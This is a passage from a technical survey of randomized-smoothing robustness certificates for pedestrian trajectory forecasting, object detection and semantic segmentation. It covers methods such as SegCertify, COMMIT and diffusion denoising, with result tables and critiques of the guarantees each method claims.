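To make a prediction, the smoothed model draws N noisy outputs, sorts them into the cells, and computes a trimmed mean in each cell. It returns one of these means at random, each with a probability equal to its cell's share of the outputs. In the example, it would forecast a path on the left about 55% of the time and on the right about 45%.

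The certificate states that for every attack up to a given size, the prediction lies in the union of the boxes with at least a computed probability. If S of the N outputs fall in a cell, the model returns that cell's mean with probability S/N. The mean is sure to lie in the cell's box if the number of outputs that miss the box is at most the number trimmed at each end. The guaranteed probability is therefore the sum, over all boxes, of the expected value of

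(S/N) × Pr(at most αS of the S outputs miss the box),

where α is again the trimmed share. The basic inequality limits how far an attack can change the probability of each cell and how far it can lower the probability of each box. Since the cell probabilities must add up to 1, the algorithm searches for the worst combination within these limits. A linear program gives a safe lower bound on the result. The estimates need fresh samples, and with M clusters the method divides the allowed failure probability among 3M of them.

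The proof requires the same cells for the clean and the attacked input. A deployed system receives only one of the two, so if it clusters the outputs anew for each input, an attack can also move the cells. Figueiredo and colleagues leave input-dependent cells to future work. They also note that boxes can't separate groups with interlocking shapes and that each additional cluster can weaken the bound.

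The method was tested on recordings from a driving simulator, in which a driver either turns left in front of an oncoming car or waits for it to pass. The oncoming car went ahead if the smoothed forecast gave a probability above 95% that the driver would wait. In 200 situations, both vehicles went in 2.5% of cases with clustered smoothing, 7.5% with the mean and 16.5% with α-smoothing. This measure doesn't penalize caution, since a car that always stopped would score zero. But the clustered forecasts were also closer to the full distribution of the base model's noisy forecasts. Their Wasserstein distance from it (how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other) was 3.80, compared with 4.70 for the mean and 5.18 for α-smoothing. α-smoothing did worst on both measures, probably because its trimming discards the less likely outcome first.

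A second test used a simulated drone whose controller can steer through either of two gaps between obstacles. In 100 flights from one starting point, the original controller crashed 36 times, the α-smoothed one 41 times and the clustered one 10 times. The main reported result for this benchmark is 90% fewer collisions than with α-smoothing. These collision results are measured rather than certified, because the certificate covers each control action separately, not the whole flight.

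### Certifying that a forecast stays put

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) bounds how far an attack can move the forecast of a pedestrian's path. It applies the mean and median bounds to each coordinate of each future position. The mean bound requires outputs with a limited range, which positions don't naturally have, so the method clamps each coordinate to the range of the model's predictions on the training data. The median bound needs no clamping and was considerably tighter.

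Their models predict 12 future positions, covering 4.8 seconds, from 9 past ones. The attack size was 0.1 meters, enough to move one past position by 10 centimeters or all nine by about 3 centimeters each. The table gives the average error at the last predicted position. The worst case is the distance from the true position to the farthest point within the bounds.

| Model | Error, original model | Error, smoothed model | Worst case within the bounds | Forecasts that collide with a neighbor, smoothed model | Bounds that contain a neighbor |
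|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly, but the bounds are wide for a crowded street. In about half of the scenes, the bound around one pedestrian's forecast contains a second pedestrian. More noise narrows the bounds and raises the error. Filtering noise out of the past positions before they reach the model improves this trade-off. For EqMotion at an error of 1.2 meters, the filter cut the distance from the forecast to the edge of the bound from 1.20 to 0.78 meters. Bahari and colleagues use a diffusion model as the filter in the version published at a 2025 conference. If the attacker can also alter the past positions of the other pedestrians, EqMotion's distance to the edge of the bound grows from 0.99 to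 1.21 meters.

The bounds come from only 100 noisy forecasts, which take less than a tenth of a second on one graphics card. However, the 2024 algorithm uses the sample percentiles without a confidence margin. At the lowest noise level, 0.08, the upper bound is roughly the 89th of the 100 sorted values. A confidence of 99.9% for just one of the 48 bounds on a path would require the 99th. The published widths are therefore estimates and somewhat too small for a certificate at the usual confidence.

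### Certifying that a forecast stays close to the truth

*TrajRS* certifies the forecast's error rather than how far the forecast moves. A noisy run counts as safe if the distance between its forecast and the pedestrian's actual path, averaged over the time steps, is within a safety distance s. With "safe" as the label, the certified radius is the same as for a classifier, and within it more than half of the noisy runs remain safe.

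For models that give several forecasts at once, TrajRS has two versions of this event. In the "optimal prediction" version, a run is safe if the best of its 20 forecasts lies within s of the true path. In the stricter version, all possible forecasts have to lie within s of the true path. To check the stricter version, the algorithm draws 1,000 forecasts for each noisy input and counts the input as safe if it can conclude that at least 99% of its forecasts lie within s.

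The main experiments used 500 examples from each of two datasets of pedestrian recordings, with 10,000 noisy inputs per example. On the dataset measured in meters, s was 2 meters. Smoothing reduced the average error of the Trajectron++ model from 0.29 meters to between 0.26 and 0.28 meters, but at the highest noise level it raised the error of the MemoNet model from 0.21 to 0.59 meters. These errors are for the best of 20 forecasts, which can be identified only if the true path is known.

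Results for the stricter version depend heavily on the model. On one recorded scene with σ = 0.3, Trajectron++ and MID reached a radius of 0.73 at s = 2 meters, about the maximum that 1,000 samples allow. AgentFormer and MemoNet had no certificate at that distance. At s = 5 meters, AgentFormer reached 0.70 and MemoNet 0.56, but an average error of 5 meters is about as far as a pedestrian walks during the forecast, which covers less than five seconds.

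The theorem guarantees less than the definitions require in two ways. The definitions allow an attacker to change each person's past path by up to r, but the theorem limits the combined Euclidean length of all the changes to r. With four people in the scene, a radius of 0.73 therefore covers changes of only 0.365 to each path if all four change equally. The theorem also certifies the share of safe runs, not the one representative path that the system returns. The algorithm checks that this path is safe on the clean input, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the path returned for an attacked input is safe.

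A vehicle on the road can't compute a TrajRS certificate, because the algorithm takes the true future path as an input. It classifies a noisy forecast as safe or unsafe by measuring the forecast's distance from that path, which isn't known when the forecast is made. TrajRS can therefore certify recorded examples and show how often a model's forecasts would have stayed accurate under attack, but it can't give a guarantee for a forecast made while driving.

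Bahari and colleagues' bounds for a single forecast require only the observed past, so a vehicle can compute them in time to act. This advantage disappears when the model gives several forecasts, because the method then bounds the one closest to the true path, which isn't known in advance. In that setting, the average distance to the edge of the bound fell from 0.99 to 0.51 meters, but a vehicle could not have determined which of the 20 forecasts the bound belonged to. Even for a single forecast, the bounds don't guarantee that the pedestrian will be inside them. If the model wrongly predicts that someone will stay on the sidewalk, the bounds may confine the forecast to the sidewalk while the person steps into the road.

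## Bounding the boxes of an object detector

A forecast of a pedestrian's path always lists the same number of positions in the same order, so each number in one noisy run has a counterpart in the next. An object detector instead outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "dog" or "car", and the length of the list depends on the image. If the noise hides one object or reverses the order of two others, the third box on the list may surround a different object in every run, in which case the median of its left edge doesn't describe any one object.

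The detector also produces its list in several stages. The network first proposes far more boxes than there are objects and gives each an objectness score, an estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object. Non-maximum suppression then drops the boxes with low scores, keeps the highest-scoring box, discards any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the rest. Chiang and colleagues treat the whole pipeline as the base model instead of analyzing these stages. They convert its list into a vector with a fixed layout and apply percentile smoothing to each number in the vector.

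### From a list of boxes to a fixed vector

The conversion takes five steps for each noisy copy of the image:

1. A denoising network removes most of the noise.
2. The detector, including non-maximum suppression, produces its list of boxes.
3. Each box goes into a bin according to its label and the cell of a 3 × 3 grid that contains its center.
4. Within each bin, the boxes line up in order of location.
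5. Each box becomes five numbers: the four coordinates of two opposite corners, and the number of its label. Infinite values fill the unused places, so that every bin has the same length in every run.

The smoothed detector returns the median of each number over 2,000 runs. If a place is empty in more than half of the runs, its median is infinite and the smoothed detector reports no box there.

The bins limit how many boxes change place in the order when the detector finds an object in only some of the runs. Suppose an image contains three dogs and two cars, and the detector sometimes misses the first dog. In those runs the other dogs may move up one place, but the cars keep their places because they are in a separate bin. The grid likewise separates dogs in different parts of the image. However, it causes problems at the borders between cells, where the center of a box can fall into one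 cell in some runs and the neighboring cell in others.

The infinite values also determine whether an attack could make a box disappear. With the attack size of 0.36 and noise level of 0.25 used in the experiments, the upper bound for each number is roughly the 1,900th of the 2,000 sorted values, which is finite only if the detector fills that place in at least about 95% of the runs. The lower bound is roughly the 100th value, so a box that appears in as few as 5% of the runs counts as one an attack might add.

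Chiang and colleagues certify a label if its lower and upper bounds are equal. With bins for each label, every box that cannot disappear meets this condition. Without these bins, treating labels as numbers can give odd results. If 40% of the runs give label 3, 20% give label 7 and 40% give label 9, the median is 7, the least common of the three.

### The worst box within the intervals

The usual measure of a box's accuracy is its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. A detection is "certifiably correct" if its label is certified and every box allowed by the four coordinate intervals has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box.

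Checking 16 boxes is enough to find the worst IoU, even though the intervals allow infinitely many. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) shows that moving an edge away from the matching edge of the true box never raises the IoU, wherever the other three edges are. The worst position for each edge is therefore at one end of its interval, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If the intervals for the left and right edges overlap, or those for the top and bottom edges do, the box can shrink to nothing and the worst IoU is zero.

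Suppose the true box is 100 × 100 pixels, the median box matches it exactly, and each coordinate has a certified interval of ±10 pixels. In the worst of the 16 combinations of interval endpoints, all four edges move inward, leaving a box of 80 × 80 pixels. Its IoU is 0.64, so the detection passes a threshold of 0.5. For an object of 40 × 40 pixels, the same intervals allow a box of 20 × 20 with an IoU of 0.25. Any square object narrower than about 68 pixels fails, even with a perfect median box. The test can be too strict because it assumes that a single perturbation can move all four edges to their worst positions, which may be impossible.

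Only this last step requires the true box, so a deployed detector can report the intervals and whether a box could disappear, but not whether the detection is certifiably correct.

Percentile smoothing can return a box that the base detector never produced, because the medians of the four coordinates can come from different runs. Chiang and colleagues write that it always returns an output that the base model can produce, so that it selects one of two competing boxes instead of averaging them, but this is true only of each coordinate separately. If three dogs fill 40-pixel squares centered at (50, 150), (100, 50) and (150, 100), and each comes first in its bin in a third of the runs, the median box is centered at (100, 100) and touches none of them. This box can't be certified as correct, because every box within the intervals would have to overlap a true box, and the median box doesn't.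 The smoothed detector still returns it as a false detection.

### Certified precision and recall on COCO

A detector's recall is the share of true objects that it finds, and its precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. The certified versions count only the certifiably correct detections. Certified recall divides this count by the number of true objects, and certified precision divides it by the largest number of boxes that the detector could return under attack. That largest number counts every place in the vector that an attack might fill.

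Varying the minimum objectness score produces a curve of precision against recall, and average precision is the area under this curve. Chiang and colleagues calculated five points on the curve and used the area under the resulting steps as a lower bound on average precision.

They tested the method on 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They used YOLOv3 as the base detector, without retraining it on noisy images. Its average precision was 48.7%. After smoothing, this fell to about 32%, and the certified average precision was about 4.2%. Part of the drop from 48.7% to 32% may come from how average precision was calculated. The published precision and recall values show that the 32% is also a five-step lower bound, but the paper doesn't say whether the 48.7% is.

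The table shows how much each part of the conversion contributes.

| Bins | Order within bins | Denoiser | Average precision | Certified average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Objectness score | Yes | 17.6% | 1.2% |
| None | Location | Yes | 21.5% | 1.2% |
| Location | Location | Yes | 28.9% | 2.7% |
| Label | Location | Yes | 29.8% | 3.3% |
| Label and location | Objectness score | Yes | 30.3% | 4.0% |
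| Label and location | Location | Yes | 32.0% | 4.2% |
| Label and location | Location | No | 9.5% | 0.4% |

The denoiser matters most, making the certified figure almost ten times higher. Using both kinds of bins more than triples the figure. The order within the bins matters less. With location bins alone, sorting by score certifies slightly more (3.2%) than sorting by location.

The method is much better at guaranteeing that an object stays detected than at ruling out false boxes, a difference that the figure of 4.2% doesn't show. With a minimum objectness score of 0.8, the smoothed detector correctly finds 21 of every 100 objects, and more than half of these detections (11) are certified to stay correct under attack. But certified precision is only 30%, compared with 92% on clean images. The detector returns about 23 boxes per 100 objects on clean images, and the certificate can't rule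 out an attack that raises this to 38.

Reducing the attack size raises certified precision more than certified recall. On the first 500 images, again with a minimum score of 0.8, recall was 16.1% without an attack. Certified recall was 13.5% for an attack size of 0.10, 9.1% for 0.36 and 6.8% for 0.50. Precision was 89.3% without an attack, and certified precision was 63.1%, 28.9% and 15.8% for the same three attack sizes.

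Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN had a higher average precision than YOLOv3 before smoothing (51.3% and 50.5%) but worse certificates, with certified figures of only 1.7% and 1.5%. Chiang and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. After smoothing, all three detectors had an average precision between 29.9% and 31.9%, so their median boxes were about equally accurate. The difference in certificates probably comes from how much the noisy outputs vary around those medians, which accuracy on clean images doesn't measure.

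Chiang and colleagues consider the certified average precision far too low for real applications, although an attack on the smoothed detector did much less damage than the certificate allows. The 2,000 runs per image also make the method hard to use in a detector that has to react in real time.

### Rotated and shifted cars

An attacker on the road is more likely to change the scene than to edit pixel values. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, a sensor that measures the surroundings as a cloud of points in space. In its threat model, the attacker can turn the car ahead by any angle or place it at any distance within given ranges. Turning a car slightly can change many pixels at once, so the L2 length of the change may be far larger than an ordinary smoothing certificate can cover.

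COMMIT divides the range of angles into steps of 0.1 degrees and smooths the detector separately at each step. Any angle in between gives an image within some distance M₁ of the image at a neighboring step, and a point cloud within some distance M₂ of the one there. The percentile certificate only has to cover these small distances. The camera and the LiDAR can have different noise levels, σ₁ and σ₂, and the ratio ε/σ in the percentile formula becomes

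√(M₁²/σ₁² + M₂²/σ₂²).

Dividing each sensor's data by its own noise level makes the noise equally strong in every direction, and lengths then combine as in Pythagoras's theorem. The lowest of the lower bounds and the highest of the upper bounds over all steps give an interval that holds for every angle in the range. This assumes that, within a very small step, the sensor data change most between the two ends. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it.

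The output is a box in three dimensions with a center, a width w, a length l, a height h and an angle. Checking corner combinations no longer works, because the overlap of two boxes can rise and fall as one of them turns. COMMIT instead divides a lower bound on the shared volume by an upper bound on the combined volume:

IoU ≥ h₁(w⁻l⁻ − A⁻) / (V + w⁺l⁺h⁺ − h₂(w⁺l⁺ − A⁺)).

Here V is the volume of the true box, and the signs − and + mark the certified lower and upper bounds. The smallest possible footprint is w⁻ by l⁻. A convex outline encloses all the positions and angles it could have, and A⁻ is the part of the outline's area that lies outside the true footprint. At least w⁻l⁻ − A⁻ of the predicted footprint's area therefore lies inside the true one. A⁺ is the corresponding area for the largest footprint. The factors h₁ and h₂ are the smallest possible vertical overlaps with the true box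 for the lowest and the highest predicted height.

Huang and colleagues tested four detectors in the driving simulator CARLA, using 62 scenes for rotation and 62 for distance. Each cell of the table gives two certified percentages. The first is the share of scenes in which the detector always reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and the second is the share in which the IoU always stays above 0.5.

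| Detector | Sensors | Rotation up to 10° | Rotation up to 20° | Rotation up to 30° | Distance 10 to 11 m | Distance 10 to 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76%, 0% | 76%, 0% | 76%, 0% | 65%, 42% | 27%, 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 89%, 100% | 50%, 69% | 50%, 53% | 68%, 79% | 61%, 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 55%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

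The headline figures for rotation, 100% certified detection and 53% certified IoU, come from different detectors. A car needs both guarantees at once, and only CLOCs provides useful levels of both over the wider ranges. Adding a second sensor doesn't always help. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, SECOND, which uses one sensor, has a better certified IoU than CLOCs, which uses two. FocalsConv also uses two sensors but has no certified IoU in any of these tests.

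These percentages are much higher than those on COCO, but the task is much easier. Each scene has one car to find, directly ahead, and the camera images measure only 64 × 87 pixels. A certificate for rotations of up to 30 degrees takes 600,000 noisy runs and holds with 95% confidence. It also requires sensor data for the scene at every step, which a simulator can produce but a car in traffic can't. Huang and colleagues therefore treat certification as a check before deployment.

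### Progress since 2020

In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) describe certified defenses for object detection as still at an early stage. Their July 2026 review of the field includes no smoothing method for detectors later than Chiang and colleagues' and no newer certified average precision for COCO.

A better denoiser is the clearest opportunity to improve on the 2020 figure. Chiang and colleagues used a small denoising network from that year. For classifiers, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced such networks with diffusion models, image generators trained to remove noise, and obtained the best certified L2 robustness at the time on two standard datasets. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improves the certificates further by making the classifier less sensitive to the changes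 that the denoiser introduces. Both papers tested only classifiers, so it is unknown how much detectors would gain.

Other researchers calculate bounds through the network layer by layer, which requires neither noise nor repeated runs. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues did this for small networks that locate one handwritten digit or one airport runway. They covered independent changes of at most 0.002 in each pixel value, and changes in the brightness or contrast of the whole image. Lébé and colleagues describe a 2025 runway detector by Nirala and Sarkar that uses a modified version of the larger YOLOv2 network on image crops of 128 × 128 pixels. Neither approach yet extends to large detectors and many kinds of object. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) masks parts of the image to give certificates against a different attack, in which a visible patch hides an object.

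LipSSD limits how strongly each layer of a detector can amplify a change in its input, except in the layers that compute the box coordinates. On the KITTI driving dataset, an attack of size 1.0 on the box coordinates reduced the average precision of an ordinary detector from 79.8% to 27.5%, and that of LipSSD from 76.8% to 70.4%. LipSSD needs only one run per image. The design doesn't yet provide a certificate, because the box-coordinate layers have no limit and these results only cover known attacks.

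*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test on COCO, but its method does not protect against the worst case. It analyzes unmodified detectors, including non-maximum suppression, under random changes of up to one or two brightness steps per pixel. For each object, the method estimates the range of the network's outputs from random samples. An optimization program then checks whether every output in that range leads to a correct box after non-maximum suppression. If the program finds a counterexample, the method estimates how close the network's real outputs come to it, removes the unreachable region around it, and checks again.

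With 37,000 samples per object, the method guarantees with 98% confidence that at most 2% of the random changes make the detector lose the object. The published rates imply that the method verified about 71% of 527 objects for the detector YOLO11x at one brightness step and 62% at two. Liu and colleagues also report slightly tighter IoU bounds than median smoothing on 50 images, but median smoothing's bounds must hold for every attack within its radius.

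The two guarantees are hard to compare by attack size alone. In an image of 640 × 640 pixels, a random change of up to one brightness step has a typical L2 length of about 2.5, seven times the attack size in Chiang and colleagues' experiment. It is still a much weaker threat because its direction is random. The guarantee against random changes leaves out 2% of them, and an attacker can search that 2% for harmful ones.

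## Certifying a segmentation pixel by pixel

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image one of a fixed set of labels, such as road, car or sky. Unlike an object detector's boxes, these labels can be matched directly across noisy runs, because every run labels the same pixels. The difficulty is the number of labels. An image from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, has 1024 × 2048 pixels and therefore 2,097,152 labels.

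### Two direct approaches that fail

Treating the whole map as a single label fails because the complete map almost never recurs under noise. Another option is to apply the classifier's procedure to every pixel and require all of them to pass, which makes the map's certified radius the smallest radius of any pixel. At the border between a road and a sidewalk, a pixel may receive either label in about half of the noisy runs, and one such pixel leaves the whole map without a certificate. The confidence level for each pixel also doesn't hold for the map as a whole. If each certificate can be false with probability 0.001, 2.1 million of them may include about 2,100 false ones.

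### How SegCertify works

Fischer and colleagues solve both problems with an algorithm called SegCertify. It abstains on unstable pixels, so they no longer spoil the certificate for the rest, and it corrects for the number of pixels it tests. The user first chooses a threshold τ of at least 0.5. A pixel should keep its label only if the label's probability under noise exceeds τ. The algorithm then takes four steps:

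1. It runs the base model on a few noisy copies of the image, 10 in most of the experiments, and notes the most frequent label at each pixel.
2. It runs the base model on n new noisy copies and counts how often each pixel receives the noted label.
3. It computes a p-value for each pixel, which measures how surprising the count would be if the label's true probability were only τ.
4. It applies the Holm correction to these p-values to decide which pixels keep their labels, and abstains on all others.

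If the noted label appears k times in n runs, the p-value is the probability of at least k successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability τ:

Σ C(n, i) τⁱ (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n.

The Holm correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With N pixels, it compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The pixels before that point keep their labels.

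With probability at least 1 − α, this list contains no pixel whose label has a true probability of τ or less. To see why, suppose there are m such pixels. When the first of them comes up in the order, all m remain to be tested, so its level is at most α/m. Each of the m p-values is at most α/m with probability at most α/m, so the probability that any of them is that small is at most α. The argument doesn't require the pixels to be independent, which is essential because they all share the same noisy runs and neighboring pixels tend to change labels together.

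For a Cityscapes image and α = 0.001, the strictest level is 0.001/2,097,152, or 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. With τ = 0.75, a pixel that receives the same label in all 100 runs has a p-value of 0.75¹⁰⁰, or 3 × 10⁻¹³, and passes. It would still pass with 98 agreeing runs, but not with 97. With τ = 0.95, 100 agreeing runs give a p-value of 0.006, which is too high, and a pixel would need at least 419 agreeing runs to pass. Fischer and colleagues use 500 runs, which allows one disagreement.

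The Holm correction loosens the significance level as more pixels pass, but this makes little difference here. Pixels with 97 agreeing runs pass only after 77% of all pixels have passed. When Fischer and colleagues instead used the Bonferroni correction, which tests every pixel at α/N, abstention on Cityscapes rose by at most 0.3 percentage points in most settings and by 1.7 points in one. Tolerating a few false certificates can reduce the number of runs more. Allowing them on up to 0.1% of the pixels would lower the minimum for τ = 0.95 from 419 runs to 270.

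Fischer and colleagues compared the approaches in a simulation with 100 components, one of them five times as error-prone as the rest. The single-label approach failed almost as soon as there were any errors, and the all-or-nothing approach failed once the bad component became too unstable. SegCertify certified nearly everything with 1,000 samples, but with 100 it abstained on many good components as the error rate rose toward 10%. This is more likely due to the test itself than to wrong first guesses, which Fischer and colleagues give as the main reason. A majority of 100 samples is almost never wrong at that error rate, but the test initially requires 93 agreeing samples, and a component with a 10% error rate gives 90 on average.

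### What an attack can still change

Every certified pixel has the same radius,

σΦ⁻¹(τ),

which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75. In their Theorem 5.1, Fischer and colleagues state that an attack within this radius leaves the abstaining model's output unchanged at every pixel where it returned a label. Their proof establishes slightly less. It shows that the label's probability stays above one half, so the label remains the most frequent one. But the probability may fall below τ, and then the abstaining model abstains.

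Suppose a pixel is labeled "road" in 80% of the noisy runs, with the same σ and τ. An attack of size 0.1 can reduce this share to 67%. "Road" is still the most frequent label, but the model now abstains at this pixel. To stay above 75% under every attack within the radius, the label would need a share of at least 91% on the clean image.

The correct guarantee is therefore that an attack can turn a certified label into an abstention but not into a different label. If the model returns a label for a pixel of an attacked image, that label's probability exceeds τ on the attacked image, so it exceeds one half on the original. A user who receives only the attacked image can therefore also tell that every label on the map is the most frequent one at that pixel for the original.

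All certified labels withstand the same attack at once. The localized smoothing of Schuchardt and colleagues reduces the pessimism of bounding each pixel separately.

### Results on street scenes, photographs and 3D shapes

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 images each from Cityscapes and Pascal Context, a collection of everyday photographs with 59 labels. They trained the base model, HRNet, on images with noise of σ = 0.25. They also tested SegCertify on 100 point clouds from ShapeNet. For each cloud, a model labels 2,048 points on an object's surface by the part of the object they belong to.

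In the table, accuracy is the share of pixels or points with a correct certified label. Mean IoU is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the labels, so a rare label such as "bicycle" counts as much as "road". At half scale, the network processes a smaller version of the noisy image, and the algorithm enlarges the result before certifying it. The number of runs is 100 for τ = 0.75 on images, 500 for τ = 0.95, 1,000 for τ = 0.75 on ShapeNet and 10,000 for τ = 0.99.

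| Dataset | Scale | σ | τ | Radius | Accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstention | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Full | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% | 93 s |
| Cityscapes | Full | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% | 92 s |
| Cityscapes | Half | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 86% | 0.54 | 10% | 76 s |
| Cityscapes | Half | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 82% | 0.49 | 16% | 229 s |
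| Pascal Context | Full | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 55% | 0.22 | 22% | 19 s |
| Pascal Context | Half | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 36% | 0.10 | 21% | 16 s |
| Pascal Context | Half | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 30% | 0.09 | 44% | 38 s |
| ShapeNet | – | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 78% | – | 16% | 54 s |
| ShapeNet | – | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 39% | – | 60% | 497 s |

An ordinary HRNet reaches 97% accuracy on Cityscapes and 77% on Pascal Context. On Cityscapes, most of the certified model's drop in accuracy comes from training on noisy images, which alone reduces accuracy to 91%. The mean IoU falls much further, from 0.81 to 0.57, so the drop is largest for small and rare objects. Certification then adds little to the drop, because the model abstains mainly on pixels that it would have labeled wrongly or whose labels don't count in the evaluation.

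Halving the image scale makes a surprisingly large difference at σ = 0.5. Fischer and colleagues explain that shrinking the image removes some of the noise. If each new pixel averages four old ones, the noise level falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the level they used to train the network.

The certified attacks are small for images of this size. Even an attack at the radius of 0.82, spread evenly over a Cityscapes image, changes each color value by less than a tenth of a brightness step. Such attacks still matter, because in one hand-picked example an attack of size 0.16 ruined an ordinary network's segmentation.

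The ShapeNet results in the table are for a model that also receives the direction the surface faces at each point, which neither the noise nor the attacker changes. Without this input, accuracy at a radius of 0.17 falls from 78% to 62%, and abstention doubles to 32%. Point clouds are harder than images in one respect, because moving a point can put it on a different part of the object, where its old label is wrong.

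Fischer and colleagues also smoothed a ShapeNet model over random rotations and reported 69% accuracy with 16% abstention. Their proof for rotation noise assumes that two successive rotations are equivalent to one rotation by the sum of their angles. This holds for rotations around a single axis but not for general rotations in three dimensions, so the reported guarantee is doubtful.

SegCertify takes 93 seconds on a full-scale Cityscapes image, about 180 times as long as a single run of the model. Computing the p-values takes about 30 of those seconds, and better software could speed that up.

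### Falling back to a coarser label

In a test on 100 Cityscapes images, SegCertify abstained on 19% of the pixels at region borders and 5% of the others. The model's predictions for a pixel are often split between related labels. If it labels a pixel "car" in 50% of the noisy runs and "truck" in 45%, neither label reaches a threshold of 0.75, but "vehicle" does because it covers both.

*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2024) applies this idea in an algorithm called AdaptiveCertify. The labels are arranged in a tree with several levels, so that "bus" belongs to "vehicle" and "vehicle" to "dynamic obstacle". The first batch of noisy runs now sets each pixel's level as well as its label. For each pixel, the algorithm averages the network's scores for each label over these runs, and it chooses a coarser level when the gap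 between the two highest averages is smaller. It then counts how often the pixel's label falls within the chosen group in the second batch, and the rest of SegCertify stays the same. The group's count can't be lower than the original label's count, so for the same first guess, a coarser level can't make a pixel less likely to pass.

Accuracy would be a poor measure of this method, since the label "everything" is always correct. Anani and colleagues therefore weight each correct certified pixel by how specific its label is. A correct pixel whose certified group contains G of the M labels counts for 1 − ln G/ln M, so a single label counts for 1. With the 19 labels of Cityscapes, a group of two, such as "human" for pedestrians and riders, counts for 0.76. The average over all pixels is the certified information gain, which for SegCertify equals its accuracy.

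The table compares the two methods on 100 images from each dataset. ACDC contains street scenes in bad weather and at night, and COCO-Stuff contains everyday photographs with 171 labels. In each cell, the first figure is for SegCertify and the second for AdaptiveCertify.

| Dataset | Abstention, all pixels | Abstention, border pixels | Certified information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.3%, 5.2% | 19.3%, 13.7% | 0.89, 0.90 |
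| ACDC | 21.8%, 16.4% | 35.0%, 25.0% | 0.62, 0.63 |
| Pascal Context | 20.6%, 16.1% | 26.8%, 22.2% | 0.55, 0.56 |
| COCO-Stuff | 21.7%, 14.2% | 26.4%, 19.3% | 0.52, 0.54 |

Abstention falls by a fifth to a third, but the information gain rises by only 0.01 or 0.02. The newly certified pixels are a small share of the image, their labels are less specific, and some are wrong. Some labels benefit more. For toasters in COCO-Stuff, the share of certified pixels rose by 65 percentage points. The method can't help at the border between a road and a car, because "road" has no coarser group in the Cityscapes tree.

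A planner that only needs to know whether something is a vehicle loses nothing from the coarser label. An attack can still change that label, because the proof assumes each pixel's level is fixed, while a deployed system sets the levels from the image it receives. An attack within the radius can make a certified label coarser, finer or absent, but it can't produce a label from an unrelated branch of the tree. If "car" is certified on the clean image, more than half of the noisy runs on the attacked image also give "car". Any group certified on the attacked image also contains more than half of those runs, so it must include "car".

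### Removing the noise before segmentation

Removing the noise before the network sees the image also helps the noisy runs agree. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) does this with a publicly available diffusion model, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues did for classifiers. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns an image into noise. By step t, the process has scaled the original image by √β and added noise with variance 1 − β, where β shrinks as t grows. To use the model in SegCertify, one finds the step where (1 − β)/β = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √β, and has the model predict the clean image in a single pass. The segmentation network then labels this prediction, and SegCertify's proof applies unchanged.

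The segmentation network needs no training on noisy images, so the system can use the best network available. Laousy and colleagues used a large vision transformer, which reached 94% accuracy on Cityscapes and 85% on Pascal Context without noise. They report certified accuracy that is on average 21 percentage points higher than SegCertify's. However, their comparisons used SegCertify with a noise-trained network only at full scale, where SegCertify performs badly at high noise. At smaller scales, they used it with a network trained without noise. The table adds SegCertify's results with the noise-trained network at its best scale. Each cell gives accuracy and abstention, with τ = 0.75 and 100 runs.

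| Dataset | σ | SegCertify, full scale | SegCertify, best scale | Diffusion model and transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.25 | 88%, 11% | 88%, 6% | 77%, 24% |
| Cityscapes | 0.50 | 34%, 40% | 86%, 10% | 65%, 36% |
| Cityscapes | 1.00 | 6%, 31% | not tested | 47%, 53% |
| Pascal Context | 0.25 | 55%, 22% | 55%, 22% | 67%, 28% |
| Pascal Context | 0.50 | 17%, 41% | 36%, 21% | 54%, 40% |
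| Pascal Context | 1.00 | 8%, 13% | not tested | 28%, 62% |

On Cityscapes at σ = 0.5, shrinking the image works much better than the diffusion model. On Pascal Context, the diffusion system is clearly more accurate, though part of the gain comes from its stronger segmentation network. In all four comparisons, the diffusion system abstains more often than SegCertify does at SegCertify's best scale.

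A low abstention rate can coincide with low accuracy. At σ = 1, SegCertify abstains on 13% of the pixels in Pascal Context but labels only 8% correctly, so most of its certificates are for wrong labels.

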